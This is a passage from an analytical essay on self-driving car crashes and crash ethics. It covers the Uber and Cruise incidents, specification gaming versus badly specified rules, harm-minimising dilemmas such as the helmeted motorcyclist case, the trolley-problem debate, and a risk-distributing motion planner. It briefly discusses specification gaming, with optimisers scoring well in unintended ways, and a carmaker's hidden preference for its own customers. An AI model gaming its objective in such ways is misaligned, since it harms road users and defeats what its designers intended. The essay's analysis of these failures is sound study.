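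The rule depended on the car being able to tell what it had hit, and where, when its sensors were least able to do so. The car's own body hid much of the woman from the lidar. A mapping error also contributed to the movement. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over offered little benefit. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

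Cruise's remote assistants, who could have helped, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath it. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly, though he says only that "one can imagine" this. The purpose stated in the recall report makes it plausible.

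Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the part that detects collisions and selects a response. Cruise says the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the collision on 2 October. The recall report doesn't explain how the new version recognises such a collision. NHTSA (2023) describes the danger more broadly in its summary of the recall, saying that any further movement after a crash can injure someone or cause another crash.

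Cruise's handling of the crash did as much as its software to end its operations in California. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first required report to NHTSA. According to a declaration in the records of the CPUC (2023), Cruise's representative reported the day after the crash that the car had stopped and contacted remote assistance, but did not report that it had then driven on with the woman beneath it. Cruise says that Quinn Emanuel's evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet two days later.

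### Gamed objectives and badly specified rules

The Tempe crash was arguably specification gaming, since the standard definition does not require a learning algorithm. The software recorded no sensor or system failure, and it held back from braking as Uber had designed it to, though the result was not what Uber wanted.

Uber's rule can be expressed as a flawed objective. Suppose a planner receives a penalty of 100 points for any collision, whatever the speed, and 1 point for hard braking. When a collision is unavoidable, the total penalty is 101 points with hard braking and 100 without it. A planner that minimised this penalty would not brake hard, just as the rule required. The test that Knox and colleagues propose would expose the flaw, because the run with the more severe impact scores better than the run with hard braking.

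But Uber's engineers had decided in advance that the car should not brake hard in such a case, so the software did not compare these two options and choose the one with the lower penalty. The boat that circled in its lagoon, by contrast, learned to score points in a way nobody had planned. If every harmful result of following an instruction counted as gaming, the term would also cover a lift that closes its doors on someone's arm because its timer has run out, and would no longer be specific to optimisation.

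The San Francisco crash fits the definition less well because the car did not correctly follow its own specification. Cruise wanted the car to stay put after some kinds of collision, and says it should have done so after this one. The software chose the wrong response because it misjudged the impact. This looks more like a failure of perception, although the rule made it worse by letting the car move while it was unclear what had happened.

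With correct perception, the software in Tempe could have recognised the pedestrian on a collision course 5.6 seconds before impact and slowed the car long before there was an emergency. But the rule itself was defective, because if a pedestrian had stepped out from behind a parked van one second before impact, it would have suppressed braking until it was too late, even with flawless perception. In San Francisco, the car would presumably have stayed still if it had detected the person underneath, so the main defect was in the information the rule used.

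The label "specification gaming" would fit better if the companies themselves had been optimising a score, for example if Uber had chosen the software versions that raised the fewest false alarms, or Cruise the versions that blocked the fewest lanes. The investigations show that Uber was concerned about false alarms and Cruise about disruption, but not that either company selected its rule by such a score.

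Both rules are more accurately called badly specified, with "specification gaming" reserved for cases in which some process selects behaviour because it scores well. The distinction affects how often to expect failures. A badly specified rule does harm only when a situation it handles badly happens to arise. Cruise estimated from past driving and simulations that its collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 16 to 160 million kilometres. A learner that scored higher whenever the flaw came into play would tend to bring such situations about, so an estimate from past driving would be too low.

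The two kinds of failure also call for different checks. Engineers could have found the flaw in Uber's braking rule by reading it and asking what would happen to a pedestrian the car detected one second before impact. When a planner or learner optimises an objective, engineers need to ask the same question, but they also have to run the optimiser and examine the results, because it may reach situations they had not considered.

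## Two motorcyclists and a bridge: minimising expected harm when a collision is unavoidable

Uber's braking rule treated all unavoidable collisions alike. Engineers could instead program a car to choose the least harmful of the collisions still possible. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, and the philosopher Patrick Lin have shown that this objective can lead to choices many people find unfair, even if the car's sensors and predictions are perfect. Their cases are thought experiments, and no published investigation seems to have found a real car making such a choice.

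### Why a perfect car can still crash

According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014), a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about three seconds to stop, and a loaded lorry needs about eight. To guarantee that it never hits anything, a car would have to predict what everyone nearby will do during that time. Robotics researchers define an inevitable collision state as one in which a robot will hit something whatever path it takes. Path-planning software can make such states unlikely, but it can't rule them out on a public road, where people and animals move unpredictably.

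*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a car waiting at a red light, with other vehicles on all sides, as a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Even if the car detects the lorry and reacts instantly, it has nowhere to go.

A car that tried to escape every conceivable threat would create new dangers. Some drivers approach a queue at high speed and change into a turning lane at the last moment. Until they change lanes, their approach looks just like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that reacted to every such approach would swerve needlessly every day.

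Taking human drivers off the road would not solve the problem either, because animals, pedestrians and cyclists would still be there. In 2000, drivers in the United States had about 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. A perfect car would avoid many of these, so the figures don't show how many collisions are unavoidable.

### A bus in the wrong lane

In Goodall's main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past the bus on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its own lane, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. Otherwise, the corners of the two vehicles collide, which is more dangerous than a full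 frontal impact.

To choose, the car needs an objective. Goodall gives a simple one:

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

Here X is one trajectory with all its possible outcomes, and x is one of those outcomes. P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that trajectory. The severity function, s, gives each outcome a number for how bad it is. For each trajectory, the car multiplies the severity of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the trajectory with the lowest total.

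With invented severities, the calculation for the bridge might look like this.

| Trajectory | Possible outcomes | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | Severe crash of one vehicle (60), certain | 60 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash of two vehicles (40), certain | 40 |
| Squeeze past on the right | No crash (0), probability 0.1; severe crash of two vehicles (100), probability 0.9 | 90 |

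The car hits the bus head-on. If the probability that the bus will return to its lane were above 0.6, squeezing past would score better. The hardest technical problem is estimating such probabilities within a fraction of a second. Goodall regards the severity function as the hardest part morally, because it has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale. If the designers decide that a collision with a full bus counts for 70 instead of 40, the car will drive off the bridge, even though the road and the vehicles are the same.

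Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a similar case with a school bus and a cliff. A collision would endanger 30 people, including the car's only occupant. If each has a one in three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10, whereas driving off the cliff would certainly kill the occupant but no one else. Sacrificing the occupant minimises expected deaths whenever the average risk of dying in the collision is above one in 30. Lin is less concerned about the arithmetic than the lack of consent, since the occupant may never have learned that the car could sacrifice them.

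Both writers stress that someone makes the decision long before the crash, perhaps years. A programmer who chooses the severities has time to think, and so bears more responsibility than a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic.

### Hitting the rider with the helmet

Goodall also mentions that a car minimising harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and Lin develops the case. Suppose an oncoming lorry breaks through the central barrier of a motorway and enters the car's lane. A motorcyclist wearing a helmet is to the left of the car, and one without a helmet is to the right. Being hit by the car would kill the helmeted rider with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.80. If the car stays in its lane and brakes, its passenger will die with probability 0.90. For simplicity, each death counts as 1, injuries count as 0, and swerving leaves the passenger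 unharmed.

The expected severity is 0.90 for staying in the lane, 0.80 for swerving right and 0.50 for swerving left, so the car swerves left, into the rider who took precautions.

This result follows from a correct calculation, since a helmet makes a collision less deadly and hitting its wearer therefore causes less expected harm. Goodall objects that such a car targets people who paid for safety. Lin also uses the word "targeting", because the designers have in effect decided in advance which kinds of people and vehicles the car should prefer to hit.

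Lin worries that some motorcyclists would stop wearing helmets to avoid being chosen. To see how strong this incentive is, suppose the car picks at random when both riders wear helmets or neither does. The table gives one rider's chance of dying in the dilemma.

| | The other rider wears a helmet | The other rider doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This rider wears a helmet | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| This rider doesn't | 0 | 0.40 |

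Each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does. But if neither wears one, each has a 0.40 chance of dying, compared with 0.25 if both do. Expected deaths rise from 0.50 to 0.80, so a car that minimises deaths in each crash could increase the total number of deaths by giving riders a reason not to wear helmets.

In practice, the incentive to ride without a helmet would be tiny. In an ordinary crash, the helmet lowers this rider's risk of death from 0.80 to 0.50, a benefit of 0.30. In the dilemma, it raises the risk by at most 0.25. If a rider faced one dilemma per thousand ordinary crashes, the dilemmas would cancel less than 0.1 per cent of the helmet's benefit. Dilemmas would have to be more common than ordinary crashes before a well-informed rider had reason to stop wearing a helmet. Riders who had only read headlines about cars aiming at helmets might overreact, but the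 objection that the policy is unfair is still stronger than the prediction that riders would stop wearing helmets.

### The sturdy car and the fragile one

When the choice is between hitting two cars, the risk to the self-driving car's own passengers matters too, because hitting something heavy is dangerous for them. Suppose the self-driving car has to hit either a sturdy SUV or a small old car, each with one person inside.

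| | Death risk for the other driver | Death risk for the car's passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the SUV | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Hit the small car | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If all deaths count equally, the car hits the SUV, and its driver bears the extra risk for having bought a safe vehicle. Lin suggests that brands known for safety, such as Volvo, might lose sales as a result. But a car that protects only its own passenger will hit the small car. The choice flips once the severity function counts the passenger's death more than one and a half times as heavily as a stranger's:

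0.05 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a weight. Goodall points out that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their customers, and that a preference hidden in a neural network might become apparent only after years of crash statistics. He therefore wants the standards for the severity function to be public.

The severity function could also use insurers' damage estimates, in which case the car would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. Or it could use statistics about people. Goodall quotes the researcher Leonard Evans's findings that, in comparable collisions, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that minimised deaths using this information would therefore steer towards young,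 sober men and away from drunk drivers. Some legal rules forbid weighing people by such characteristics, but the objective itself does not exclude them.

### Leaving out protection, or staying in the lane

Designers could make the severity function ignore protection by assigning every motorcyclist the same risk, such as the two riders' average of 0.65. Swerving left and swerving right then have the same score, so the car has to choose at random or by some small difference in the geometry. The rider with the helmet is no longer at a disadvantage, and wearing one is always worthwhile. But if the car chooses at random, the expected number of deaths per dilemma rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and designers would have to accept this increase openly.

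Lin finds it troubling to leave a choice between lives to chance, without any deliberation, when there may be reasons to prefer one option, however distasteful those reasons are.

A stricter rule would forbid the car to swerve into anyone who isn't already in its path. The car would then stay in its lane and brake, leaving the passenger with all of the risk. In the example, this raises the expected number of deaths from 0.50 to 0.90. If braking cut the passenger's risk to 0.40, a car that minimised expected deaths would also stay in its lane, so the rule wouldn't increase them.

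The rule also stops the car's software from steering into a motorcyclist riding alongside to avoid hitting something or someone else. The only people at risk are those who were already at risk before the software intervened. But the rule needs a definition of the car's path, which is not obvious on a curve or halfway through a lane change.

### Is this specification gaming?

Goodall blames the unfair results on "computers' inherent literalness and humans' inability to articulate our own morals". This sounds much like specification gaming. To count the helmet case as an instance of it, one has to accept four premises:

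1. The car picks the trajectory with the lowest expected severity.
2. The severity function leaves out things people care about, such as fairness, responsibility and the difference between doing harm and allowing it.
3. The car can get into situations in which these omissions change its choice.
4. The designers did not intend the resulting choice.

A planner that scores trajectories by expected harm picks the one with the lowest score by definition, but it compares only the trajectories it generates, and its estimates may be wrong. Other self-driving cars may not be programmed to minimise expected harm. Uber's car followed a fixed rule for emergencies, and some neural networks imitate human drivers. Goodall warns that people may act to save themselves, for example by pushing another car into oncoming traffic, so a network that imitates them could cause similar harm.

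Helmets affect the car's choice only if its estimate of injury severity depends on them. Engineers would not necessarily have to program this in, because a model trained to predict injuries from crash records might learn the effect of helmets by itself, provided the records included helmet use and the car could detect helmets. It would then be more likely that nobody had considered how helmets would affect the car's choice.

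The simple severity function in the example counts only deaths. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) explains that the form of the objective doesn't require this limitation. The description of an outcome can include how it came about, so a death that the car causes can receive a higher number than one it fails to prevent.

Keeling illustrates why this matters with a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save them. A car that minimised deaths would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to kill someone would be too demanding.

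Giving more weight to harm the car causes than to harm it allows can produce this choice. If there are three pedestrians, a death the car causes has to count more than three times as much as one it allows. But in the example with the two riders, the weight applies equally to swerving left and swerving right. A weight above 1.8 keeps the car in its lane, because 1.8 × 0.50 is 0.90, the expected harm of staying there. Below 1.8, the car still hits the rider with the helmet, and no weight makes it hit the other rider.

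Responsibility raises a different problem. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car stopped at a crossing while a pedestrian walks in front of it. A distracted driver is about to hit the car from behind. The automated car could escape by moving into the next lane, but the other car may then hit the pedestrian. A car that minimised harm would stay put and absorb the impact, even if its passenger ended up paralysed in all four limbs, because that is less bad than the pedestrian's death. Goodall expects most people to reject this, since the passenger did nothing wrong and may feel entitled to get out of the way.

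In Lin's version, children are on the crossing and the passenger faces only a minor injury, such as whiplash. He concludes that a car that moves aside is responsible for the children's deaths, much as if it had removed a shield protecting them. According to Goodall, US common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. Before adding a term for responsibility, designers would have to decide whether moving aside counts as killing or as declining to help.

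Fairness is even harder to express in a formula that scores one crash at a time. Part of the complaint is that the car always hits the rider with a helmet instead of the one without, even though each choice looks defensible by itself because it minimises the risk of death.

The dilemma arises only when a car has enough control to choose between collisions but not enough to avoid them all. A rough calculation suggests that this is uncommon when the danger is a stationary obstacle. Suppose a car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, or move sideways into the next lane at 5. At 50 kilometres an hour, it needs about 11 metres to stop and 16 to change lanes, so if it has room to swerve, it also has room to stop, and there is no dilemma. At 100 kilometres an hour, it needs about 43 metres to stop and 33 to change lanes. If an obstacle appears between 33 and 43 metres ahead, the car cannot stop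 in time but can still choose whether to swerve.

Even then, braking in a straight line would reduce the impact speed to about 48 kilometres an hour or less, which a belted passenger in a modern car would usually survive. A car that minimised deaths would therefore brake rather than hit a motorcyclist. The helmet case requires a motorcyclist on each side and a greater danger ahead, such as the oncoming lorry or several people in the road, so it is very rare but not impossible. Wet roads would widen the range of distances because stopping takes much longer on them.

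Even rare events happen when people drive enough miles. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* mentions an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If one dilemma arose every 12 billion miles, there would be 1,000 a year. That rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it.

A car gains nothing by getting into a dilemma, unlike the racing boat, which scored well by circling in its lagoon. All the options in a dilemma have high expected harm, so a planner that looks far enough ahead will try to avoid it.

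Everyone at OpenAI agreed that the boat should finish the race. People disagree about which motorcyclist the car should hit, even though they could agree on the facts and the formula. Some would accept hitting the rider who has a better chance of surviving, because fewer people die that way. Others would find that unfair. Lin mentions another view, that the car should hit the rider without a helmet because he acted recklessly.

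Goodall, who did most to publicise the helmet problem, still recommends a system that minimises overall damage as a first step. He would add widely accepted rules, such as that injuries are preferable to deaths and that the car should protect vulnerable road users first. If the rules conflict or don't cover a case, he would have the car brake and try to evade.

Public opinion doesn't settle what the car should be designed to do. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) discusses surveys in which Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people want other people's cars to minimise harm but would prefer their own to protect them. In 2016, a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would always give priority to their occupants. After a public outcry, he said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided. Nyholm suspects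 that many of the critics did not expect to own one of these cars, which would fit the surveys.

Philosophers also disagree about who should decide how a car weighs lives. Some propose that each owner choose, with or without limits, and one group has suggested an "ethical knob" for this. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone would be safer if all cars had the same settings. Lin calls individual settings a terrible idea, because an owner could choose them on racist grounds.

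The most serious objection to calling the helmet case specification gaming is that the designers may have considered the case and accepted the result. If so, the car does what they intended, and their critics disagree with them about values. Rewriting the formula would then be a concession to the critics, not a correction. The test Knox and colleagues propose for loopholes can't settle this, because someone first has to decide which run is bad. That was easy for the boat, but it is what the designers and their critics disagree about in the case of the two riders.

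The objection doesn't cover every case. Designers might write "minimise expected deaths" without thinking of helmets and be appalled to learn what their cars did. That result would fit the standard definition, because the cars' behaviour went against what these designers intended. The same would be true if riders gave up their helmets and total deaths rose. Almost everyone who chooses such an objective wants fewer deaths overall, and the formula would have failed to achieve that because it counted only the deaths in one crash. The figures above make this unlikely, but it would be a clearer case of a flawed specification than the unfairness is.

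### The dispute over trolley cases

The motorcyclists and the bridge resemble the trolley problem, a family of philosophical cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may do this, but most also think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, although the numbers are the same. Several researchers have argued that such cases are of little use for self-driving cars, and Keeling replies to them.

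Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm, and that "considering trolley dilemmas" is very unlikely to produce better cars. Keeling agrees that these dilemmas won't help anyone write better driving software, but says that criticising them for this is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. He uses them to test the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters, and the cases of the surgeon and the skidding motorcyclist suggest that it isn't.

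This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only harm matters, but De Freitas and colleagues called avoiding harm the main goal, at least in the passage Keeling quotes. An engineer can accept that doing harm differs from allowing it and still think that a month spent improving pedestrian detection would save more lives than a month on the severity function.

Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car can get into a real trolley case, because a car going fast enough to face a dilemma probably lacks the control to decide, and a dilemma is unlikely at speeds slow enough for a meaningful decision. The braking calculation above partly supports him. Keeling thinks the bridge case is plausible, but argues that it wouldn't matter if such cases never occurred. The ideal gas law describes many real gases well, even though it assumes particles with no size, which no real gas has. Similarly, an artificial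 case can show which features of an action matter, and a car may meet those features in messier situations.

The comparison can show what matters, but not whether a flawed severity function will ever hurt anyone, which depends on how often a car faces the relevant choice. Himmelreich's doubts about control are important to that second question, and only data from real traffic could settle them. Goodall answers that cars trade one person's risk against another's all the time, for example when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. Planners that spread risk in ordinary driving put numbers on such trade-offs long before a collision becomes unavoidable.

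Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that trolley cases leave out too much. As Nyholm summarises their view, these cases involve only a handful of factors, set moral and legal responsibility aside, and treat the outcome of each choice as known. People who program real cars can't make any of these simplifications. Nyholm and Smids also regard reasoning about risks as different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes.

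Keeling accepts that trolley cases can't provide the whole answer. On uncertainty, he replies that a decision under risk needs both the probabilities of the outcomes and a separate judgement of how good or bad each one is. Trolley cases concern only the judgement, and there is no point in calculating an expected value before deciding what is valuable. In Goodall's formula, trolley cases help to determine s, while sensors and predictions supply P.

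But people may care about how risk is divided before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose one trajectory gives a single person a 50 per cent chance of dying, and another gives ten people a 5 per cent chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 either way, but many people would rather spread the risk. A severity function that only counts deaths gives no reason to prefer either trajectory. Keeling's description of an outcome is broad enough to include how risk is divided, but a trolley case with certain results can't show how much that division should count.

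Himmelreich next objects that trolley cases suggest explicit rules, while developers increasingly use neural networks that have none. Keeling largely concedes the point, and he considers it decisive against algorithms that some philosophers have designed to take a dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. These philosophers also assume that the car knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive.

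One of these algorithms, by Derek Leben, is meant to be fairer than adding up harm. It chooses the action that makes the lowest chance of survival among the people involved as high as possible. In the example with the lorry, the lowest chance is 0.50 if the car hits the rider with the helmet, 0.20 if it hits the other rider and 0.10 if it stays in its lane. Leben's algorithm therefore also steers the car into the rider with the helmet. Prioritising the worst-off person instead of minimising total harm doesn't remove the problem, because a helmet improves the wearer's chances under either rule.

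Keeling recommends using trolley cases to work out what makes an action right, and giving the results to the engineers, philosophers and others who design the car together. One candidate principle, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, can permit a death that is part of the same event as saving more people, but not one that is merely a means to saving them. It seems to allow a car to swerve away from five people even if it hits one, but forbid it to ram the skidding motorcyclist. It gives no reason to prefer either rider. If a neural network controls the car, the engineers still have to turn the principle into training data, a reward or a limit on what the network may do, any of which could introduce new flaws.

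Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases address the wrong question. People use them to find a moral answer, but society needs a compromise, because people who disagree deeply about morality have to live with the same cars. Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept the answer but denies that this is enough, because a majority could accept something immoral. Laws against theft and murder also rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. Both points seem right, and the two positions are closer than they first appear, because moral arguments can rule out some severity functions and a political decision has to choose among the rest.

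### What surveys and sensors can settle

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that public opinion should help decide how cars behave in dilemmas. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, welcomes this but thinks the book neglects engineering.

Many surveys force people to choose whom the car should save, which can strongly affect the results. In one experiment by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 79.7 per cent preferred to save people of high social status when they had to choose, but only 12.7 per cent did when they could ask for equal treatment instead. Paulo and Kirchmair report that even with this option, 81.6 per cent still wanted to save the larger number of people and only 17.9 per cent wanted equal treatment. Hölzer checked the experiment's supplementary material and believes that Paulo and Kirchmair swapped these two figures. If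 he is right, only 17.9 per cent wanted to save the larger number, and designers can't assume that the public wants a car that minimises deaths.

Hölzer also doubts that cars could act on such preferences. Current systems can't reliably detect someone's age, gender or social status, or always tell how many people are present. A helmet may be easier to detect than social status, but the car would still have to recognise it in time and estimate how much protection it gives.

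The same limits can cause unequal treatment that nobody chose. Small children are harder for sensors to detect, and training data may include too few people from some groups. A severity function that counts everyone equally doesn't correct this, because a car that detects a child later than an adult also brakes later, which puts the child at greater risk before the planner has compared any severities. Hölzer adds that a system that minimises the total number of crashes may shift harm from people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists. Developers can look for such effects without solving a trolley case, by measuring detection and injury rates separately for each group.

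Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in a crash, rather than evasive action. This would avoid the choice between the two motorcyclists and require less of the sensors, since the car would not have to detect who was wearing a helmet. It would also be easy to explain in advance. But braking isn't always the safest option, as Lin notes, citing wet roads and vehicles following too closely. Goodall says that braking and swerving together often works better at motorway speeds. A default that allowed the car to swerve only into empty space would keep most of the benefit of swerving, though it would still leave the passenger facing the lorry when there was a rider on each side.

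## A planner built to distribute risk

Cars divide risk between people whenever they choose where in the lane to drive, even though they rarely have to choose between two collisions. Suppose a self-driving car has a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist at more risk, while moving towards the lorry puts the car's own passengers at more risk, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), uses this example to introduce a planner that weighs such risks explicitly.

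Nobody would notice the choice on a single trip. But suppose a fleet passes cyclists 100 million times a year, and driving 20 centimetres closer to them raises the chance of a collision from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million. The fleet would then hit 10 more cyclists a year. Developers have known about such choices since at least 2014. A patent from that year by Dolgov and Urmson describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large lorry on one side and a small car on the other. If it keeps further from the lorry to reduce the overall danger, people in small cars, who were not consulted, will over time have more crashes than lorry drivers.

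The question is then how much risk a car should impose on each person, not whom it should kill. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, partly credit this framing to *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). Goodall had also pointed out that a car may have to accept a small risk to its passengers to spare others an equal or greater one. People may be more willing to accept this than the surveys about dilemmas suggest. Participants in a study by Krügel were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

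### Estimating the risk to each person

The final version of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, selects a trajectory ten times a second. Each time, it generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user the car has detected. It then sorts them into groups by validity, which depends on whether the car can physically follow them, whether they lead to a collision and whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. Finally, it calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available group and selects the one with the lowest cost.

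Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts the most likely path of each road user, with a bell-shaped distribution of possible positions around it. If 2 per cent of the distribution for a cyclist's position one second from now overlaps the space the car will occupy, the collision probability at that moment is 2 per cent.

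These probabilities cover only uncertainty about where people will go, not about whether the sensors have detected them. A pedestrian the sensors miss therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk. Geisslinger also points out that part of a distribution can fall where nobody could be, such as beyond the edge of the road, which makes the planner underestimate the risk on the road.

Harm is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the collision would seriously injure someone. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

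Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The harm is then

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants c to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on where on the vehicle the impact occurs.

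If a 1.5-tonne car hits a cyclist and bicycle weighing 100 kilograms together at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. If the car instead collides with a 15-tonne lorry at the same relative speed, the car's speed changes by about 9.1 metres per second and the lorry's by 0.9. The cyclist in the first collision and the car's passengers in the second undergo nearly the same change in speed, but the model assigns more harm to the cyclist because bodywork protects the passengers.

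The model ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. It also has no input for helmets, so the planner has no reason to steer towards a motorcyclist because they are wearing one. Geisslinger and colleagues also made the model treat impacts on the driver's and passenger's sides as equally harmful. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side do more harm because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so a planner using the raw figures would have had a reason to hit cars on the passenger's side.

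Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately don't decide whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, and their harm formula levels off as serious injury becomes certain. If an impact already has a harm of 0.95, a much faster one can add at most 0.05, although it may be far more likely to kill. Braking then does little to reduce the harm the planner calculates, which is a milder version of the flaw in Uber's rule for emergencies.

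The planner also takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole trajectory. This is a reasonable shortcut, because adding up the risks at successive moments would count the same possible collision several times. But it means that driving beside a cyclist for two seconds is assigned the same risk as passing in half a second, as long as the peak risk is the same.

### A choice on which the principles disagree

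The planner's cost for risk combines four principles. In the corrected form that Geisslinger gives in his dissertation, it is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

- J_B is the total risk divided by n, the number of road users.
- J_E measures inequality, as the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J_M gives priority to the worst-off. It is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ.
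- J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them.

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. When a valid trajectory is available, the planner adds costs for lost time and discomfort.

Suppose the car has to pass between the cyclist and the lorry, and each trajectory could lead to only one collision. The numbers are invented, and the lorry driver's risk is small enough to ignore.

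| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Person at risk | Cyclist | Car's passenger |
| Collision probability | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Harm | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Risk | 0.008 | 0.012 |

A planner that minimises total risk drives close to the cyclist. A planner that gives priority to the worst-off drives close to the lorry, because the greatest possible harm is then 0.4 instead of 0.8. A planner that favours equality also drives close to the cyclist, because the two people's risks then differ by only 0.008.

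Combining the principles requires an exponent, γ, on the harm, because collision probabilities are so low that risks are much smaller numbers than harms. Without it, the harm of 0.8 would far outweigh the other terms. Geisslinger chose γ empirically to bring the terms to a similar size. With equal weights of 1 and γ = 20, the total for driving close to the cyclist is 0.004 + 0.008 + 0.0115 = 0.0235. The total for the lorry is 0.006 + 0.012 = 0.018, plus a negligible amount for the worst possible harm, so the car moves towards the lorry. With γ = 30, the cyclist total falls to about 0.013, and the car moves towards the cyclist. A seemingly technical constant can therefore determine who bears the risk, even if the company publishes its weights.

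In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the planner partly for such conflicts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their critique as saying that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger sees the conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, because each one alone can lead to absurd choices. Under equality alone, the planner would choose the certainty of the greatest possible harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them. A weighted sum makes such extremes less likely, but it doesn't establish how much extra risk a society should accept for more equality.

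### Asking people for the weights

Geisslinger tried to answer this with an online survey. Participants saw nine pairs of options for distributing risk between two people, without knowing which person they might be. In one pair, the first option gave one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other unharmed. The second gave one person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm. Both options carry a total risk of 0.48. Choosing the first suggests a concern for the worst outcome, while choosing the second suggests a concern for equality.

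After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained. Their average weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off and 11.7 per cent for equality. Some combination of the three principles could explain all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent if people had answered at random. But most participants were men in their twenties and most were German, and individual weights varied widely.

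The weights may also mean something different in the planner than in the survey. The survey seems to have used harms without the exponent, and chances of harm far higher than those in ordinary driving. The exponent shrinks the term for the worst-off, so that term's weight of 35 per cent is weak evidence of what participants wanted.

Someone has to choose the weights even if no survey settles them. The US federal government asked developers to consider ethics in its 2016 guidelines but dropped this request from the 2017 version, according to Goodall (2017) in *Risk Management*. He expected industry to lead the development of any specific standards.

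### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard planner that had no risk term in its objective. With equal weights for the principles, their planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one and greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists. However, simulated accidents did about as much harm to people outside the car with their planner as with the selfish one.

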